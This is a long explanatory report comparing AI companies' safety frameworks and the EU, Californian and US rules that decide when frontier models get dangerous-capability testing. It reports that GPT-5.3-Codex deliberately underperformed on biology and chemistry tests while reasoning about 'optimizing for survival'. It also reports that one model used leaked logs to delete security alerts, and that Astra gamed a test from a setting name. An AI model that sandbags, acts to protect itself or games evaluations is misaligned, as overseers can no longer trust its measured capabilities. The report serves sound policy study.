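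Under version 2.2, model B's threefold gain required no further testing, while model C's 4.5-fold gain required a full assessment. Version 3 gives no figure, so Anthropic has to decide in each case whether the gain is significant. The schedule is stricter, however, because a Risk Report covering both models is due within six months whatever happens. Anthropic has to publish that analysis, but it can decide how much new testing the analysis needs.

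The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic compares a new public model with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in the system cards that accompany releases, and not just with those in the latest Risk Report. This avoids repeated analysis, but it also moves the baseline to more recent models. If B's system card analyses its risks, C must be significantly better than B to qualify, and a gain of 1.5 times may not be enough. The regular Risk Reports are then the main protection against a series of gains that are each too small to qualify.

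Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, citing a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

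*Responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, anticipated that some people would be upset by the retreat from "hard commitments". It pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed version 3.0 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), initially disliked the new version. Their main concern was that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, which they thought made it more likely to release a dangerous model. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal to others that the danger was serious. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and because the old promise already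 had an exception. Since version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

They also describe an incentive problem in the old policy. Crossing a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. In a Risk Report, it can say that the danger is high without having to halt. They think this makes it easier to be honest, though it also means that a frank report may not lead to any action.

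Williams and Freund most valued the coverage of internal models, because a model can be dangerous before its release. They also said that no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. Their main remaining complaint was that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3 requires outside review only if a model is "highly capable", meaning above the research threshold, and the public report leaves out information readers need to judge it. They expected the effect on other companies to depend on whether those companies copied the reports or only the weaker commitments.

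GovAI also noted that version 3.0 no longer mentions radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain why. In version 2.2, cyber operations were a capability under investigation, never a formal threshold, and Anthropic promised to test for them either before or after release.

Version 3.0 also dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. It kept a single research threshold, close to the old AI R&D-5, and Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case for models that reached AI R&D-4. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was getting hard to rule out that a model had reached AI R&D-4. The change fits Anthropic's general view that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous, but it also removed an obligation that the company might soon have faced.

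### The research threshold in late 2026

Anthropic had to clarify the remaining threshold repeatedly. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic said that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers, since doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. In July it considered a case in which AI tools sped up research a great deal, but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of improvement were diminishing. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing process. It conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

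Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly caused in large part by automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. If progress normally increased effective compute ninefold each year, progress at double the rate would increase it about 81-fold.

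Assessing the second route is very different from testing a model. A developer can score a model on a set of software tasks, but to know whether progress has doubled, the developer has to compare several generations of models with an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much the form of argument has changed in other areas too. Its case on misaligned models rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and most of the others concern how the models are inclined to behave and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

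METR, whose staff had complained about access in 2024, saw a private version of that report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the private report's figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

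Readers can't do much to check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based this decision on forecasts for future models and the general pace of progress, not on anything it had seen its current models do. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the company is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because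 the filing concerns a trend and the system card concerns a single model. Acting on a forecast also makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But the filing does not say which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.4 of its policy commits the company to delays only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. Otherwise, the company can choose whether to pause. Version 3.4 was still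 in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

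## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: early tests that trigger deeper ones

OpenAI and Google DeepMind run inexpensive automated tests on new models, then examine the high-scoring models more closely. OpenAI uses the early scores to judge whether a model may already have reached a dangerous level of capability, while DeepMind uses them to judge whether it could do so before the next round of tests.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

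OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under its Preparedness Framework: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). To qualify, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

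Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
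| Cybersecurity | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

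OpenAI's rule for all three Critical levels is to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

OpenAI calls its screening tests scalable evaluations. They are automated, and each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. A deep dive can include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

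OpenAI runs the full set of scalable evaluations on every frontier model it plans to release. It does the same for any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it. OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's old fourfold rule, which let smaller upgrades skip further testing. It may also need to retest an existing model if it changes how people can use that model, for example by releasing the weights. Smaller versions of a model that OpenAI has placed below High usually need no extra safety measures.

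### What an indicative threshold looks like

OpenAI based the indicative threshold for one of its biology tests, TroubleshootingBench, on human performance. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, changing several steps if a procedure came from a published paper. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and the failed result it would cause. Twelve other experts then took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%.

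OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model it released that September, gives a score of 48.4%, or 63.5% when adjusted for refusals. OpenAI thinks the test may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it.

The adjustment matters because models often refuse biology questions. On another set of laboratory questions, GPT-5.2 refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which explained an apparent drop in its score. When deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI counts these responses as correct, which could overstate what the model knows.

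A score above an indicative threshold does not automatically place a model at High. OpenAI's committee also considers other evidence, including how reliable the test is. If every score is below its threshold, the committee can end the assessment there but doesn't have to. Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI has no such written default, but it has taken much the same approach in its most important decisions.

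### Changes to the framework

The current text is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented it as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with clearer guidance on testing and safeguards. New training methods for reasoning had let the company release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, and occasional deep dives to check those tests.

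OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. It also removed persuasion, which it now handles through usage policies and investigations of misuse. It split the category of model autonomy, keeping self-improvement as a tracked risk and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a new list of research categories. The list covers abilities that OpenAI thinks it cannot yet measure well enough, or that could weaken its other protections. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

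Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar exception.

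*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published after the change, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but criticized OpenAI for not saying how confident it must be that safeguards work. It raised particular concern about the cyber thresholds, because cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High triggers safeguards against the model misbehaving. If OpenAI sets the cyber threshold too high, those safeguards will also come too late.

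In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework to cover more capable models and the environments they operate in.

### ChatGPT agent and biological weapons

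On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject over many steps, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the system as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI tried several elicitation methods, including testing a version trained not to refuse, and treated the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The web browser made scores harder to interpret because a model could look up an answer without being able to work through the problem. For some tests, OpenAI therefore plotted only results from models without web access. This gives a cleaner measure of reasoning, but a novice using ChatGPT agent would have the browser too. A low score without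 it suggests that the model could not solve the problem alone, but the whole product might still help the novice.

The biology indicators remained mixed for later models. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex beat the median expert, who scored only 22.1%, on 350 virology questions. It still scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates on questions about errors in common laboratory procedures. OpenAI continued to treat its models as High, which is consistent with its threshold because the threshold concerns help to a novice.

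OpenAI also had a practical reason to act early. It had started preparing safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching High, so it could release the product with safeguards before establishing whether the model had reached High. If it had waited for proof, that proof might have come from someone misusing the model.

Treating a model as High is only useful if the safeguards work. A review called *ChatGPT Agent* criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it had implemented the High security standard, and described that standard as too vague for outsiders to check. It also criticised the company for not addressing risks from misalignment. OpenAI's plans made autonomy important to those risks, but the reviewer saw no sign that the company was measuring it.

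### GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a benchmark for each skill.

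The first was a set of professional capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well on these as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

To test how consistently a model succeeds, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks web applications with known real-world flaws. The model received only a general description of the job and could not see the applications' source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks three times each and averaged the results, so that one lucky success would not hide two failures. The new model scored 90% and the old one 87%.

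The third benchmark consisted of 15 scenarios on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, while GPT-5.2-Codex had passed 8. In one newly passed scenario, the model had to identify, without being told, a program on the network that was worth taking apart, then find a copy and work out how to exploit it. Earlier models had needed a substantial hint.

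GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet OpenAI's thresholds on all three benchmarks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary consistency. The CVE-Bench results are weak evidence of a change, because a gap of three percentage points over 102 runs is about three runs, which could easily be chance. The range results are better evidence, although a pass mark of one success in 16 attempts is a lenient test of whether an attacker is reliable.

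OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. The capture-the-flag tasks tested isolated skills, and CVE-Bench covered only web applications. The range had fewer distractions than a real network and lacked the active defences of a well-protected one.

The model also found two unintended routes through the range. In each case, a logging service exposed secret information, which the model used once to delete security alerts and once to obtain a password that it should have found another way. After OpenAI fixed the faults, GPT-5.3-Codex solved one scenario as intended but still failed the other. The shortcuts made the original scores unreliable, but finding them was itself a useful hacking skill.

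Irregular, an outside security company, ran deeper tests on a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It gave the model up to 1,000 turns per task, web search and a way to continue if it gave up. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% at avoiding detection. The older GPT-5.2 did as well or better in all three groups, though Irregular tested it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex did not solve any of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack.

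Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concluded that the model was strong on well-defined tasks and weaker at long-range planning, adapting to a scenario and evasion. It described High as a cautious position a company might take when early indicators suggest possible danger.

OpenAI said that it could not rule out High and added the safeguards, although it could have used Irregular's results to argue that the model was still below that level. The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and asking people who frequently used its riskier abilities to verify their identity. This was reasonable because the company could still sell the model and defenders could still use most of its abilities.

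A low score may also mean that a model is hiding its ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, it wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. If OpenAI cannot overcome such sandbagging, its framework allows it to use a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability.

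### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next level of cyber ability, Critical. The company tightened security, monitored all of the model's work as an agent, and paused activities that did not meet the new requirements.

The deeper tests produced much stronger evidence here than in the earlier cases. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one, so OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data had inflated the score. The company built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6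 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts at OpenAI then tested the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met the Critical threshold. The company released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

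OpenAI used its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench to decide that GPT-5.3-Codex might be High. Seven months later, it retired both because models had saturated them.

The decision also tested the rule to halt development. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. After its July test reached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. But it continued work on Astra that met the new security requirements, and on 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework. The delays were substantial, and OpenAI described its new safeguards before release. It is much less clear that OpenAI had specified the Critical standard as version 2 had led readers to expect.

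In biology, Astra remained below OpenAI's preliminary indicators for Critical. The company tested the model's predictions against unpublished laboratory data on harmless or low-risk systems and, where necessary, used versions of the model that would not refuse.

| What the model had to predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
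| How mutations would affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses would enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria would evolve | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

OpenAI admitted that setting such thresholds was difficult. It set them for the last three tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the tests and the thresholds. The results are evidence against Critical ability in biology, but each of these predictions involves far less than a complete weapons project.

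OpenAI also retired an older test in which models had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target. Each group of five contained one correct answer, but that number was supposed to be hidden from the model. Some versions of Astra inferred it from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting in the test environment. The released model nevertheless scored zero, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor.

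### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, becoming the third of the leading AI companies to adopt such a policy. The framework is organised around critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if a model had no additional safeguards. The company relies on early warning evaluations to detect them.

Each of these evaluations has an alert threshold. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind set the thresholds to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. A model that triggers an alert may not be at that level yet, but the company needs to test further and prepare a response while there is still time.

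For misuse, the response can include filters, monitoring, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and stronger security to prevent theft. If the available safeguards would not be enough, DeepMind may pause release or further development.

The size of the gap matters because developers improve models between tests. Suppose danger rises steadily by one unit a month, the critical level is 10 and tests happen every three months. An alert at 9 would leave only a month to respond, and a model that scored 8.9 at one test would be well past the critical level by the next. An alert at 7 would catch the model in time if the tests were accurate and progress did not speed up. DeepMind has to make a similar estimate, but danger has no single scale and the rate of progress is unknown.

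The cyber tests draw on a framework that DeepMind published in 2025. Its researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had recorded. They identified seven typical attack patterns and divided each into stages, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's goal. For each stage, they considered how much time, money and skill an attacker needs and how far AI might reduce them.

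The bottlenecks are the stages of an attack that take people a lot of effort and that AI might make much easier. The researchers wrote 50 tasks to test the skills involved. These tasks are a better guide to real danger than a general collection of hacking puzzles, because a model could solve many puzzles without helping with the step that stops attackers. They also cover skills that ordinary cyber benchmarks often neglect, such as avoiding detection. However, the method depends on recorded attacks, so it could miss an attack that people have rarely tried but that a capable model might make practical.

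In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached DeepMind's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but the company did not think the model had reached the critical level. DeepMind sped up work on safeguards because it thought a later version might reach that level within months, and it continued testing with harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved nearly all the hard tasks in the original set but completed none of the new, more difficult ones from start to finish. It also reached the alert threshold, and DeepMind again judged it to be below the critical level.

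DeepMind has also published tests of abilities that a model would need before it could deceive its developers.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), of Google DeepMind, introduced the third version of the framework in September 2025. They said it covered more risks and refined how the company assesses them, and they described the policy as an evidence-based way to stay ahead of severe risks. The current version is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April.

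According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update added a new kind of capability level alongside the critical ones, strengthened security against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, and combined misalignment and AI research into one risk area. The analysis describes the new levels and stronger security as improvements, but it describes the new governance section as thin and DeepMind as still relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

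### Triggers, margins and disclosure

Both companies set their own triggers. OpenAI sometimes uses the scores of human experts or a survey of outside specialists, but its leadership decides whether a model is High or Critical. DeepMind also decides whether a model that sets off an alert has reached a critical level. Outside testers can provide evidence, as Irregular did, but they can't make either company accept their conclusions.

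DeepMind's design has the clearer safety margin because it deliberately places the alert below the critical level. When a model reaches OpenAI's indicative thresholds, it may already have crossed into the dangerous level. OpenAI gains some margin by using tests that are easier than real attacks and counting refusals as correct answers, and it starts preparing safeguards when it expects a model to cross soon. Neither company's margin has a meaningful overall size, because the dangerous levels are defined by what a model could help someone do rather than by test scores.

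OpenAI's system cards include many scores, some pass marks and a reason for each major decision. OpenAI's framework allows the company to withhold details for safety or to protect its intellectual property. The account of the GPT-5.3-Codex decision gives scores for the cyber benchmarks but no pass marks, even though reaching those marks was the main reason for the decision. DeepMind's published reports usefully distinguish between an alert level and a critical level, but that distinction doesn't show how much time the company has left to respond.

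*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

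The low scores don't prove that the companies test badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do, and compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their rules. They also acknowledged that companies may need some discretion while the science is uncertain. OpenAI similarly says it uses judgement alongside test scores because the tests have flaws and its understanding of the risks is changing.

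For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used that discretion to add safeguards when it could have argued for waiting. But it could make the opposite decision next time under the same wording. Stelling and colleagues found that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its promises. They calculated that a company adopting the best practices already present among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median.

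## European and US rules on which models must be tested, and when

Companies set their own triggers for testing and can change them. The European Union and California have instead set the first trigger in law, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The US federal government selects models by their hacking ability, which it measures with a classified test.

### The European compute line

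The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The lower tier starts at 10²³ floating-point operations for models that can generate language, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, an announcement reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. Developers in this tier must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

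Models in the upper tier, those with "systemic risk", must be tested for dangerous capabilities. These models match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its total training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the lower tier.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact are comparable, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

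### Light tests and full assessments

The Act gives little detail about how to test models. That detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on the most advanced models and a statement from the experts who led the drafting.

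Signatories commit to two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. A trigger point could be an amount of training compute, a period of time, a wider group of users or access to a new tool. Anthropic's old fourfold rule would have qualified. Signatories then look more closely or start a full assessment, depending on what they learn from these tests, from monitoring after release and from reports of serious incidents.

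In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Every full assessment covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but as a signatory it still has to assess harmful manipulation.

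Signatories to the Code must complete the full assessment before they put a model on the EU market, even if the light tests are reassuring. A worrying result can bring the full assessment forward. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, by contrast, a reassuring result on a low-effort comparison can end the testing. Signatories must also repeat the assessment before they release a materially changed version, for example one with new tools or more computing time per answer. They must update their report on their most capable models to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or they will release a stronger one in less than a month.

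The rules are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. These models still get the light tests, but without a release, the full assessment has no fixed deadline.

### The exemption for similar models

Signatories can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and the dangerous ability in question. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

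A developer that relies on a reference model doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators, send the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of its report. It still has to do its own assessment, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

A reference model must normally have had a full assessment, but any model on the market before the Code's publication can also serve, even if nobody assessed it to this standard. This exception probably matters little for the strongest models, because few of them would score as low as a model from early 2025. It is more useful to a company with many smaller models.

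### Standards for the evaluations

The Code is more specific than most company policies about what a proper evaluation requires. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and give it the kinds of tools it will have in use. They must also try to minimise sandbagging. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal workings.

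The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications for testers, such as a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published and widely used evaluation of their own, or three years' work in the field. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for testing, for most risks and methods. That is about as long as version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed for a comprehensive assessment, but far too short for a large laboratory trial with novices.

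Developers must also use qualified outside evaluators who do not depend financially on the company. They are exempt if they search early and find nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. Because experts in these subjects are scarce, companies may use this exception often. A company that does so must treat the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

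That decision must include a safety margin for poor elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and much of the rest depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". It does require measurable risk levels for the four listed risks, including at least one level that the model has not reached.

The AI Office receives the developer's report, redacted only where national security law requires it, while the public gets a summary at most. The report must include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can check whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, and it can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days late.

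### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list, but the EU AI Act still applies to any models they offer in the EU.

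The EU obligations began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

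The office may not have enough people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. They noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had hired leading specialists by offering higher pay and recruiting faster, although it has no regulation to enforce.

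The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) has the text. The law covers general-purpose "foundation models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and counts compute from any later fine-tuning towards the total.

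Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified version, giving basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Most duties related to testing apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must also disclose the results of those assessments and any role outside evaluators played, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

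SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below OpenAI's for severe harm, so a company using a definition like OpenAI's could miss risks that the law covers.

California's law does not say which tests to run, how long they should take or who should do them. In effect, it makes companies' voluntary triggers binding, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following that framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million.

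SB 53 goes further than the European Code in one respect. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

### The federal framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that selects models by ability instead of compute. It created a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

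The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order explicitly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out.

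The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions*, an October article by the policy analyst Adam Conner (2026) for the legal site Lawfare, lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. It is also unclear whether a participating developer can still share its models with other governments, which would matter to the UK AI Security Institute.

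The government has a decent reason to keep the benchmark classified, since the questions could reveal what US agencies know about attacking computer systems. Its reason for withholding the procedure is less clear. Outsiders can't tell whether biological abilities count, how high the threshold is or what happens to a model that crosses it.

Conner also doubts that participation is really voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner wrote for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites two events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them out of public use until 1 July. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a wider release in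 July.

Both events came before the framework was ready, so they don't show how officials select models under it. But a company deciding whether to offer a model for early access will remember them.

### Two models on either side of a line

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose a company that has signed the Code and has revenue above $500 million trains three models. Model A has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. Model B is the same size but is trained on 18.5 trillion tokens, which puts it just above the threshold. Model C has ten times as many parameters as B and uses the same data.

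| Model | Training compute | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10²⁴ | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data | No duties for this model |
| B | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Also a full risk assessment before release, outside evaluators and a report to the AI Office | No duties for this model |
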